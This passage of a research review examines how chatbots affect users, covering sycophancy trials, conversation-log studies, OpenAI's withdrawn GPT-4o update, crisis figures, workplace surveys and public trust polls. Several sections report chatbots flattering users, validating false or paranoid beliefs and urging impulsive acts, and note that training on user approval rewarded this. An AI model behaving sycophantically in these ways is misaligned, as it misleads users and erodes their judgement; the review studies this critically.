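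A chatbot's friendly manner improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month and did not appear in the measures of health. The argument for a relationship-seeking chatbot therefore depends on enjoyment, which developers have to weigh against the attachment the chatbot creates.

A chatbot's agreement may do more lasting damage. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a 2026 paper, extends the single-session experiments on quarrels to a three-week trial. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those given a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The main finding is in the title, but Zhao and colleagues note that this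 trial, like Kirk's, found little change in broader psychological wellbeing.

Comparing the three chatbots with each other is more useful to a designer than comparing them with no chatbot. People without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so they also missed 12 sessions of thinking about a personal dilemma. The groups with a neutral or challenging chatbot had those sessions too, so comparing them with the flattering chatbot's group can isolate the effect of flattery.

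## Records of real conversations and product incidents

Records of ordinary conversations show how people use chatbots for their own reasons, whereas people in a trial follow the researchers' schedule and know that someone will study the results. Large collections of these records also include behaviour too rare for most trials to catch. But nobody assigned the users to different kinds of chatbot, so it is hard to tell why they behaved as they did, and the records usually end before the consequences appear.

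### How often people question an answer

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Ahana Biswas and Yu-Ru Lin of the University of Pittsburgh examined 489,283 exchanges, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Some came from conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had shared publicly. The rest came from ChatGPT users who had agreed to let researchers collect their conversations. A language model sorted each user's message into one of four categories:

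- checking, which means asking for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?")
- challenging, which means disputing the answer or offering a correction
- accepting, which means carrying on without visible doubt
- not qualifying, mostly because the answer contained nothing to check or the user's message didn't engage with it

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the qualifying exchanges, which made up about three-quarters of the total. A message that both asked for a source and offered a correction counted as challenging.

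It is hard to say whether 28.7% is too low or too high, because nobody established which answers were right. The figure also leaves out anyone who read an answer and left without replying. People who notice a mistake may be more likely to write back, which would make users look more sceptical than they are. But the records don't include clicks or private checking, so someone who opened a link or searched the web before carrying on counts as accepting the answer.

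Among the answers that qualified, 31.9% invoked an outside authority, with phrases such as "research suggests", but only 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high. Biswas and Lin audited about 20 of the answers their software had flagged and found that only two-thirds invoked an authority, which would lower the share to about 21%. The second figure may be too low, because the saved records can omit sources that users saw on screen. Perplexity is a search tool that displays its sources, yet only 0.5% of its saved answers contained a web address. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that many answers sounded sourced without giving users anything to open. Links helped people reject wrong answers in experiments, but users don't get that benefit when their chatbot supplies no links.

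Biswas and Lin also examined which features of an answer were associated with users checking it, after adjusting for topic, model, length and position in the conversation. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. Uncertainty was the only feature clearly associated more with checking than with challenging, and the difference was small. Most other features were associated with both. After a refusal, for example, the ratio of checking to accepting was 83% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 109% higher.

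Users also checked and challenged responses more often when they contained web addresses. This doesn't show that links make people sceptical, since a chatbot may include a link when the user has already asked for evidence or the subject is controversial.

In conversations about technical help, users checked more but challenged less when an answer expressed uncertainty. Perhaps a programmer who reads that a fix may depend on the software version asks about the version instead of coming back to say that the fix failed. In general, though, the features of an answer predicted the user's next message barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55. The topic, purpose and stage of the conversation predicted it slightly better, with an AUC of 0.59.

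Conversations also varied widely around this average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14%) than in writing (5%), possibly because programmers soon find out whether code runs.

One person checked a sample without seeing the model's labels and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels, 92% of the "challenging" ones and 81% of the "accepting" ones. No second person repeated the check, so we don't know whether others would label the sample the same way. If many of the mistaken "accepting" labels were given to questions or objections, people questioned more answers than the 28.7% figure suggests. The conversations are not a random sample either, and people presumably published the ones they found interesting.

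### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI can study its users' conversations without waiting for users to share them. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. They wrote 25 questions for a language model to answer about each conversation, such as whether the user sought support or whether ChatGPT used a pet name like "honey". The model first answered five broad questions, on subjects such as loneliness and dependence, and went on to the narrower ones only if a related broad question suggested that the conversation was relevant.

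The researchers focused on users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which they expected to encourage emotional use. They compared a random sample of these users with heavy users, defined as anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. Heavy users showed every emotional cue more often, and some more than twice as often.

Most heavy users still showed little emotion. Among about 6,000 who spoke mainly English, the typical user showed most of the cues in fewer than 1% of conversations. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each cue, so the people in the top tenth may differ from one cue to another. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a public summary by OpenAI and its partners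 at MIT, describes emotional engagement as rare and warns that averages across the platform may hide its effects.

A survey of 4,076 users is consistent with this. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. Phang and colleagues could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people, and those who called ChatGPT a friend generally showed more emotional cues. This is some evidence that the automated questions measured something real.

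The researchers also followed heavy users over time. For most, emotional cues stayed level or declined, but they increased for a small group. The records don't show why.

Records of real conversations can be misleading about causes. In a preliminary sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most emotional cues appeared between three and ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the 28-day trial, where researchers assigned people to use voice or text, text conversations contained more emotional cues per message. The gap in ordinary use therefore probably has more to do with who chooses to speak to ChatGPT, and what they talk about, than with the voice itself.

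### Conversations that may weaken users' judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for disempowerment in Anthropic's records of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They call a conversation disempowering if it leaves someone with less accurate beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't reflect the person's own values. This is closer to harm than emotion in a conversation, which is not a sign of harm. It is seldom possible to tell from a single transcript whether someone was disempowered, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for it. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger version rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

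Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software, which accounted for about 40% of all use. People who use a chatbot mainly for personal advice can therefore face a considerable risk even when the overall rate is low.

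Claude caused the problem more often by agreeing too readily with what users already believed than by inventing facts, which was rarely the cause. For instance, it told users they were right to believe that relatives or colleagues were spying on them. In other conversations it called a partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. Users generally asked for these judgments and messages, and they seldom pushed back.

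Sharma and colleagues also found signs that some of the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had done something that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it because "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

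To find out whether users disliked such conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| What was at risk | Share of thumbs-up when there was potential for harm | Share of thumbs-up when there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| The user's own value judgements | Above average | Below average |
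| Actions that reflect the user's values | Above average | Below average |

This pattern makes sense if people rate a conversation poorly only once they realise it went wrong. Someone who regrets a message knows there is a problem, while someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy thinks the chatbot has helped. A company that trains on immediate approval would then reward the chatbot for encouraging false beliefs as well as for giving good advice. However, the ratings don't prove that bad advice earns approval, because people who already like Claude may both rate it highly and let it make more of their decisions.

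Training on more than raw approval doesn't necessarily solve this. Anthropic had also trained a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Sharma and colleagues gave it 360 invented conversations designed to get Claude to take over the user's judgement, with up to 32 possible replies to each. Choosing the replies it scored highest had little effect on how common disempowering answers were.

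Among user-rated conversations, potentially disempowering ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, people may rate fewer conversations for that reason, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample even if nothing else had changed.

The severity ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but there are only four levels, and a difference of one can turn a mild case into a moderate one. Potential for harm is also not the same as actual harm. Someone who asks for help with every word of a difficult letter may be glad of it later. A reader's comment on *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a forum post about the research, raises the opposite worry, that good advice might slowly erode people's habit of deciding for themselves. That erosion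 would not be visible in a single conversation.

Anthropic has since studied personal advice more directly, using a sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. It kept one conversation for each of roughly 639,000 users and selected those in which people asked what they should do. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7, which it trained with data on giving guidance, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The improvement extended to other subjects, which suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy if they measure it.

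### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A case report describes one failure in detail. Biswas and Lin, for example, recount how a US federal court sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023 for submitting fictitious court decisions that an AI had generated. The case shows that professionals can rely on invented sources, but not how many do. A case report is most useful when it also explains how the failure happened, because others can then look for the same weakness.

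OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is an unusually useful case because the company described the decisions that led to it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains a model by having it write replies, scoring them on qualities such as accuracy and safety, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

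The checks before release had the same weakness. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, reproduced in the OpenAI forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

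The episode shows that users' approval can help a harmful change get through both training and testing at a large company, but not how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no test of whether retraining the model without the ratings removed the sycophancy. The explanation is still plausible because it fits the ratings of Claude and the experiments in which people trusted an agreeing chatbot more than a critical one.

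The account also doesn't establish that the update harmed any particular person. If someone left their job that weekend after ChatGPT praised the idea, the transcript would show the praise, but not whether they would have left anyway.

OpenAI promised that in future, problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when users liked the model in tests. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and pay more attention to its expert testers.

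### Figures on users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates how many people show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT and how much an update to GPT-5 improved its replies. The figures below come from that publication. An "unwanted" reply is one that falls short of the behaviour OpenAI wants.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Estimated drop in unwanted replies in recent use | Acceptable replies in automated tests, before and after | Drop in unwanted replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
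|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 27%, then 92% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 77%, then 91% | 52% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 80% | 50%, then 97% | 42% |

Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the first group at 560,000 a week and the second at 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding the two figures would count some people twice.

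The estimates are uncertain because the signs are so rare. Suppose five in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the software detects four of them. If it also wrongly flags three of the other 9,995, it will report a rate of 0.07% instead of 0.05%, and almost half of its flags will be wrong. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

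Even perfect counts would not show how ChatGPT affected these people. Many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and some may turn to one because they are already in crisis. ChatGPT might have made things worse for some and persuaded others to call a helpline, but the weekly total would include both groups without separating them.

The evidence that ChatGPT's replies improved is stronger, but clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated test showed. In the automated test on mental health, the share of unwanted replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. Clinicians found a drop of only 39% when they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. The comparison with GPT-4o should have shown the larger drop, because OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 had already reduced poor replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% relative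 to that model.

The clinicians' review and the automated test covered different sets of conversations, which may explain part of the gap. OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned to meet the guides' standards better than it meets a psychiatrist's. The clinicians reached the same verdict as each other on a reply between 71% and 77% of the time.

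None of these measures tracked what users did after the conversation. A reply can meet every clinical standard and still fail to help, and a person in distress may stop confiding in a chatbot that keeps recommending a helpline. To know whether its replies helped, OpenAI would need to follow up with users, which is difficult to do without intruding on them at a bad time.

OpenAI has since added protections beyond the wording of individual replies. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions parental controls, introduced in September 2025, and plans to let adults name a trusted contact. In May 2026, the company turned to risks that become clear only over time. For example, a question about medicine doses may seem harmless unless ChatGPT knows that the user talked about wanting to die the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*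 (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations.

In OpenAI's own tests, the new measures improved safe replies by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% across separate conversations. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Graders gave the summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some may have misstated what a person had said.

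OpenAI says it keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, but it doesn't say in its announcement whether users can read or correct them. Someone who knew about the summaries might hold back information that would have prompted ChatGPT to offer help.

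## Surveys of workers and the public

Surveys can include people who never use a chatbot, who are missing from conversation records. They can also measure what users think of the company behind the chatbot, which those records rarely reveal. Surveys supply most of the evidence on psychological safety in its original sense, as a belief about one's colleagues. However, most of these surveys questioned each person only once, so they show which attitudes go together but not which came first.

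### Psychological safety and AI use in one firm

In *Safety First*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of a multinational consulting firm. The employees rated 11 statements about their teams, such as "It is easy to ask a member of this team for help", and said whether they used AI tools in their work. AI users also reported how often they used the tools and how long ago they had started.

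About 56% used AI. With each extra point on the safety scale, the odds of using it (users divided by non-users) were 1.30 times as high (95% interval 1.13 to 1.49). Starting from 56%, a one-point increase corresponds to a predicted rate of 62%. One point is a large difference, about 1.6 standard deviations. An increase of one standard deviation corresponds to a predicted rate of about 60%.

Other features of people's jobs mattered more than psychological safety for whether they used AI. About 70% of directors used AI, compared with 50% of consultants, but directors scored only 0.10 points higher on psychological safety. By the same calculation, that 0.10-point gap would account for less than one percentage point of the difference in use.

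Among people who already used AI, psychological safety did not predict how often they used it or how long ago they had started. Each additional point of safety was associated with an increase of 0.08 steps on a six-step frequency scale, and the interval (−0.02 to 0.18) is consistent with at most a small association. Reich and colleagues suggest that safety helps people start using AI, after which their use depends on usefulness and habit. This is plausible, but an employee who tried AI and stopped because colleagues mocked her would count as a non-user, so the survey can't show whether safety helps people keep using AI.

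It also cannot show that safety led anyone to start using AI. A good manager might both make a team feel safe and arrange AI training, and the researchers did not adjust for how useful employees found AI or how confident they were with it. People who fear their colleagues' judgement may also be less willing to admit that they use AI, with some reason, since people who disclosed AI use in the experiments described earlier lost others' trust. Part of the association could therefore reflect who admits to using AI.

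Reich is the chief technology and innovation officer of Avanade, a technology consultancy, and other members of the team work for Avanade, Kyndryl and FieldPal.ai. Companies that sell AI services benefit from learning how to get staff to use them, and from presenting the answer as important. The paper's coefficient for the association is not standardised. If it were, it would be about 0.09, below the range of 0.10 to 0.20 that the paper cites for social influence in earlier research on technology. The paper describes the two associations as similar in size. The paper also gives the safety scale as seven points in one place and five in another, so it is unclear whether the average score of 3.91 means that staff felt fairly safe or close to neutral.

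Even if the effect were strong, an AI developer could do little with it, because the statements concern how teammates treat each other. A friendlier chatbot wouldn't make it safer to tell the team about a mistake. A developer does have limited influence, for example in deciding whether managers can read what staff type into a workplace assistant.

### Why workplace studies differ

Reich and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study of teachers by Shen, Qiu and Wang, in which psychological safety and trust both predicted whether teachers intended to keep using AI in the classroom. Much of the difference may arise because the teacher study measured intentions, which are easier to report than to carry out. Teachers may also face more constant scrutiny than consultants, since a parent can object to AI-assisted grading at any time. Reich and colleagues add that the teacher study included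 trust as a second predictor, but this explanation is less convincing because including trust would normally leave less variation for safety to explain.

Studies also differ in the kind of safety they measure. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, surveyed 162 nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals who had used an AI triage system for at least three months. The system recommended how urgently each patient needed care, and the nurse made the final decision. The researchers defined psychological safety as being able to use, question or override the AI's recommendation, or report concerns about it, without fear of blame. Nurses who felt safer viewed the system more favourably (a standardised coefficient of 0.40), and those who viewed it more favourably were more likely to intend to use it (0.63). Nurses who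 found its recommendations easier to understand also viewed it more favourably (0.39). All these answers came from one questionnaire, so a nurse who liked the system may have rated everything about it highly.

This definition captures appropriate reliance better than a question about whether people use AI at all. A nurse who fears blame for overriding the system may follow it even when she thinks it is wrong, which would increase use and endanger patients. Psychological safety could help by letting her reject that advice. Jiang and colleagues measured attitudes and intentions but not triage decisions, so their study can't show whether nurses who felt safer caught more of the AI's mistakes.

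*Psychological safety mediates link between AI adoption and worker depression* (Dolan, 2025) describes a South Korean study of whether AI adoption affects psychological safety, rather than the reverse. Byung-Jik Kim, Min-Jik Kim and Julak Lee surveyed 381 employees three times over several months. Employees first rated how far their organisation had adopted AI in areas such as personnel and finance, then how safe they felt at work, and finally their symptoms of depression. Those in organisations with more AI felt less safe, and those who felt less safe had more symptoms. The study found no direct link between AI adoption and depression. The link between AI and lower safety was weaker where employees considered their leaders ethical.

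This need not contradict the consulting survey. An employee may choose to try a chatbot because her team is supportive, but may become afraid to admit a weakness if her company brings AI into personnel decisions. The Korean researchers spread their questions over three surveys but measured each variable only once, so they can't show that anyone's sense of safety fell or depression increased after AI arrived. Organisations that adopt AI quickly may also be cutting jobs, which could affect both.

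How employees see the technology may matter too. *Perceived Generative AI Complementarity in Relation to Job Engagement and Job Embeddedness* (2026), also from South Korea, found that workers on digital platforms who saw generative AI as complementing their work felt more psychologically safe. Again, the researchers asked everything at one time, so it may instead be that people who feel secure are more inclined to see AI as a help than as a threat.

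In the largest workplace study, frequent AI use was more strongly associated with clear guidance from employers than with trust in leadership. For *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026), an economist at Gallup, used its surveys of more than 30,000 American employees from 2023 to early 2026. Employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week, after adjustment for their backgrounds and other workplace practices. Trust in leadership, which he groups with psychological safety, was associated with an increase of only 1.6 points. Uncertainty about the rules may deter people more than their colleagues do. Someone who doesn't know whether she may paste a client's document into a chatbot has good reason to avoid it, even if her team is kind. But frequent users may also be more likely to notice that a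 strategy exists.

Makridis also looked at burnout and engagement, which most studies of adoption ignore. Frequent AI users without a clear strategy reported more burnout than non-users, by 0.115 standard deviations, and were no more engaged in their work. With a clear strategy, frequent use was associated with higher engagement. He writes that a clear strategy also tends to reverse the association with burnout, but the published estimates suggest that it only reduces it, to about 0.04. Because Gallup surveyed the same people repeatedly, he could compare each person's answers over time, and the engagement result became smaller but did not disappear. Fixed differences in personality therefore can't explain the remaining association, but a new manager could have improved both the strategy and the job.

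### Whether people think chatbots help or hurt

The public is more pessimistic about chatbots as emotional support than about most other uses. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults whether AI chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*).

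| Support for | Do more to help | Do more to hurt | Not sure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| Depression | 17% | 36% | 33% | 14% |
| Loneliness | 19% | 39% | 27% | 14% |

Pew draws its panel at random from American addresses and weights the answers to match the population. The margin of error is 1.8 percentage points for the whole sample. Of the panel members Pew contacted for this survey, 86% took part, but the response rate is 3% when it also counts people who declined to join the panel or later left it. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education between people who answer surveys and people who don't, but not for every difference.

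Adults under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to say chatbots do more to hurt lonely people (49% against 32%), but they were also more likely to have an opinion. In the younger group, 15% were unsure, compared with 40% of the older group. Among people who chose either "help" or "hurt", the younger group was, if anything, slightly less negative, with about 68% choosing "hurt" compared with 74% of the older group. Asian Americans were the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expected chatbots to help with loneliness than to hurt (37% against 25%).

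People answer differently when asked about themselves. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 45% of 496 American adults said that talking to chatbots had not changed how lonely they felt, 10% said it had made them less lonely, and 5% said it had made them more lonely. The other 40% had never talked to one, so about three-quarters of chatbot users reported no change. The groups reporting less and more loneliness were small, at about 50 and 25 people.

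The two surveys measure different things. Pew asked about people who go to a chatbot for support, while Verasight's respondents included anyone who had used one, perhaps only to write a letter. News of suicides and delusions may also affect what people believe about strangers more than what they notice in their own lives. Neither group can know how users would have felt without the chatbot. In the French trial described earlier, people enjoyed their daily conversations but ended up lonelier than the comparison group. Someone like that could sincerely tell a pollster that the chatbot had helped.

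Opinions are more favourable about practical uses. In *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* (2026), Pew reports that it asked adults in February 2026 whether using chatbots helps or hurts their productivity, knowledge and creativity, and that more chose "helps" than "hurts" for all three. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* gives the figures as 30% against 5% for productivity and 21% against 11% for creativity. Pew's chart shows shares of all adults, about half of whom use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users think chatbots help their productivity.

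Users rate chatbots' health advice even more highly. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report that 34% of adults in the June survey used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, such as understanding a lab result. Of these users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and 48% found it somewhat helpful. People who found it useless have probably stopped asking, and those who still ask can't always tell whether the information is correct. In the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, people rated the justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones.

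In the health survey, 18% of all adults said they used a chatbot to get health information they were uncomfortable talking about, which is about half of those who use chatbots for health. Only 29% of people who use chatbots for health were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with one, while 26% were not too comfortable or not at all comfortable. People may use a chatbot to avoid a doctor's judgement and still worry about what the company does with what they tell it.

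### Trust in the companies

Use of AI chatbots has grown even though many people distrust the industry. *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 49% used chatbots, while 59% distrusted companies and 67% distrusted the government to manage AI responsibly. At least some people must therefore use products from an industry they distrust, which is expected given the difference between trust and reliance.

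Survey questions about trust in a company also differ from questions about trust in its product. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) asks people how far they trust each AI brand "to do the right thing". Someone who expects ChatGPT to answer most questions correctly but thinks OpenAI would sell her data might answer "not much". Researchers could infer little from her low score about whether she would accept a wrong answer from ChatGPT about a medicine.

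For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight asked 1,690 American adults in June whether they trusted the US government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe. 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to say, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. When asked about regulations the industry had proposed for itself, 43% thought the rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans preferred that multinational bodies and public-private partnerships oversee AI.

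### Whether a developer's openness changes trust

A company might hope to overcome this suspicion by publishing its safety tests and admitting its failures. The closest experiment to this is *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* by Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in which 600 people in Singapore rated short descriptions of invented AI companies. Each description combined five features, each with three levels. The researchers discarded each person's first 13 ratings as practice and analysed the next 27. The table shows how much each feature raised the rating compared with its lowest level.

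| Feature | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining how its AI works | Selective explanations: +0.87 | Full explanations: +1.82 |
| Concern for society | Envisions benefits but ignores customers' feedback: +0.69 | Envisions benefits and uses feedback: +1.52 |
| Standards it follows | National: +0.47 | International: +0.62 |
| Training data | Large amount from public sources: +0.43 | Small amount designed for the task: +0.02 |
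| Reliability | Handles some complex conditions: +0.12 | Handles many complex conditions: +0.14 |

A company with the lowest level of every feature received an average rating of about 2.9. The paper doesn't state the range of the rating scale, so the figures are most useful for comparing features. Full explanations raised ratings about 13 times as much as the best reliability did.

Even at the lowest level of reliability, the company's technology could "perform its tasks in standard environments". Participants were choosing between a product that works and one that works in more situations. Many may not have needed the second, so we can't conclude from their choices that people don't care whether AI works.

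The transparency in these descriptions was equally abstract. Participants read that a company provided full explanations but never saw one, so they could not misunderstand it or react to bad news in it. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people may value such openness because it allows others to examine the technology for them. That is reasonable if somebody does examine it, but a company could get the same credit by announcing that it is open, whatever its documents contain.

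Real disclosures include facts that count against the company, and these can lower trust. In the British experiment described earlier, people who saw a chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, felt less warmly towards it and were less persuaded. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, argues that companies that disclose these risks gain little credit and may invite criticism, because most of their competitors disclose nothing. When companies stay silent, outsiders can't tell which ones manage their risks and which ignore them. This argument is about incentives, and the study doesn't measure trust.

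No experiment appears to have tested whether a developer's real safety reports or incident disclosures change people's trust in it. Such an experiment would have to separate the effect of the failure from the effect of admitting it. Readers of OpenAI's account of its withdrawn GPT-4o update, for example, learn both that the model flattered users and that the company was willing to explain why. Researchers could tell one group only about the failure, give a second group the company's explanation as well, and give a third an outside investigator's explanation. They could then give everyone advice from the model, some of it wrong, and see whether those who had read about the failure checked it more carefully. A questionnaire alone would measure only whether the explanation had improved the company's reputation.

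### Wanting transparency and using it

In Verasight's June survey, 89% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to publish safety test results for their strongest models, and the same share supported independent review before release. But the published answers on disclosure range only from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with no "not sure". On other questions in the survey that allowed for uncertainty, between a third and more than half of people chose that answer. The disclosure question also left out possible drawbacks, such as a later release or a higher price. The support is probably real, but many people may not have thought much about the subject before being asked.

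Some surveys ask people to predict their own trust. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that a large majority of AI users support slowing down AI development and say this would help build trust. Such predictions are weak evidence because nobody has experienced such a slowdown. Even people's accounts of what they already do can mislead, since they seem to check answers less often than they say.

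People can consistently want information to be available and not read it. Few diners read a restaurant's hygiene report, but they may want inspectors to publish it so that the owner has a reason to clean the kitchen. Safety tests could work the same way. If a hospital reads that a model often misjudges drug doses and decides not to buy it, the hospital's patients are safer, even though they never heard of the report and their trust in AI hasn't changed.
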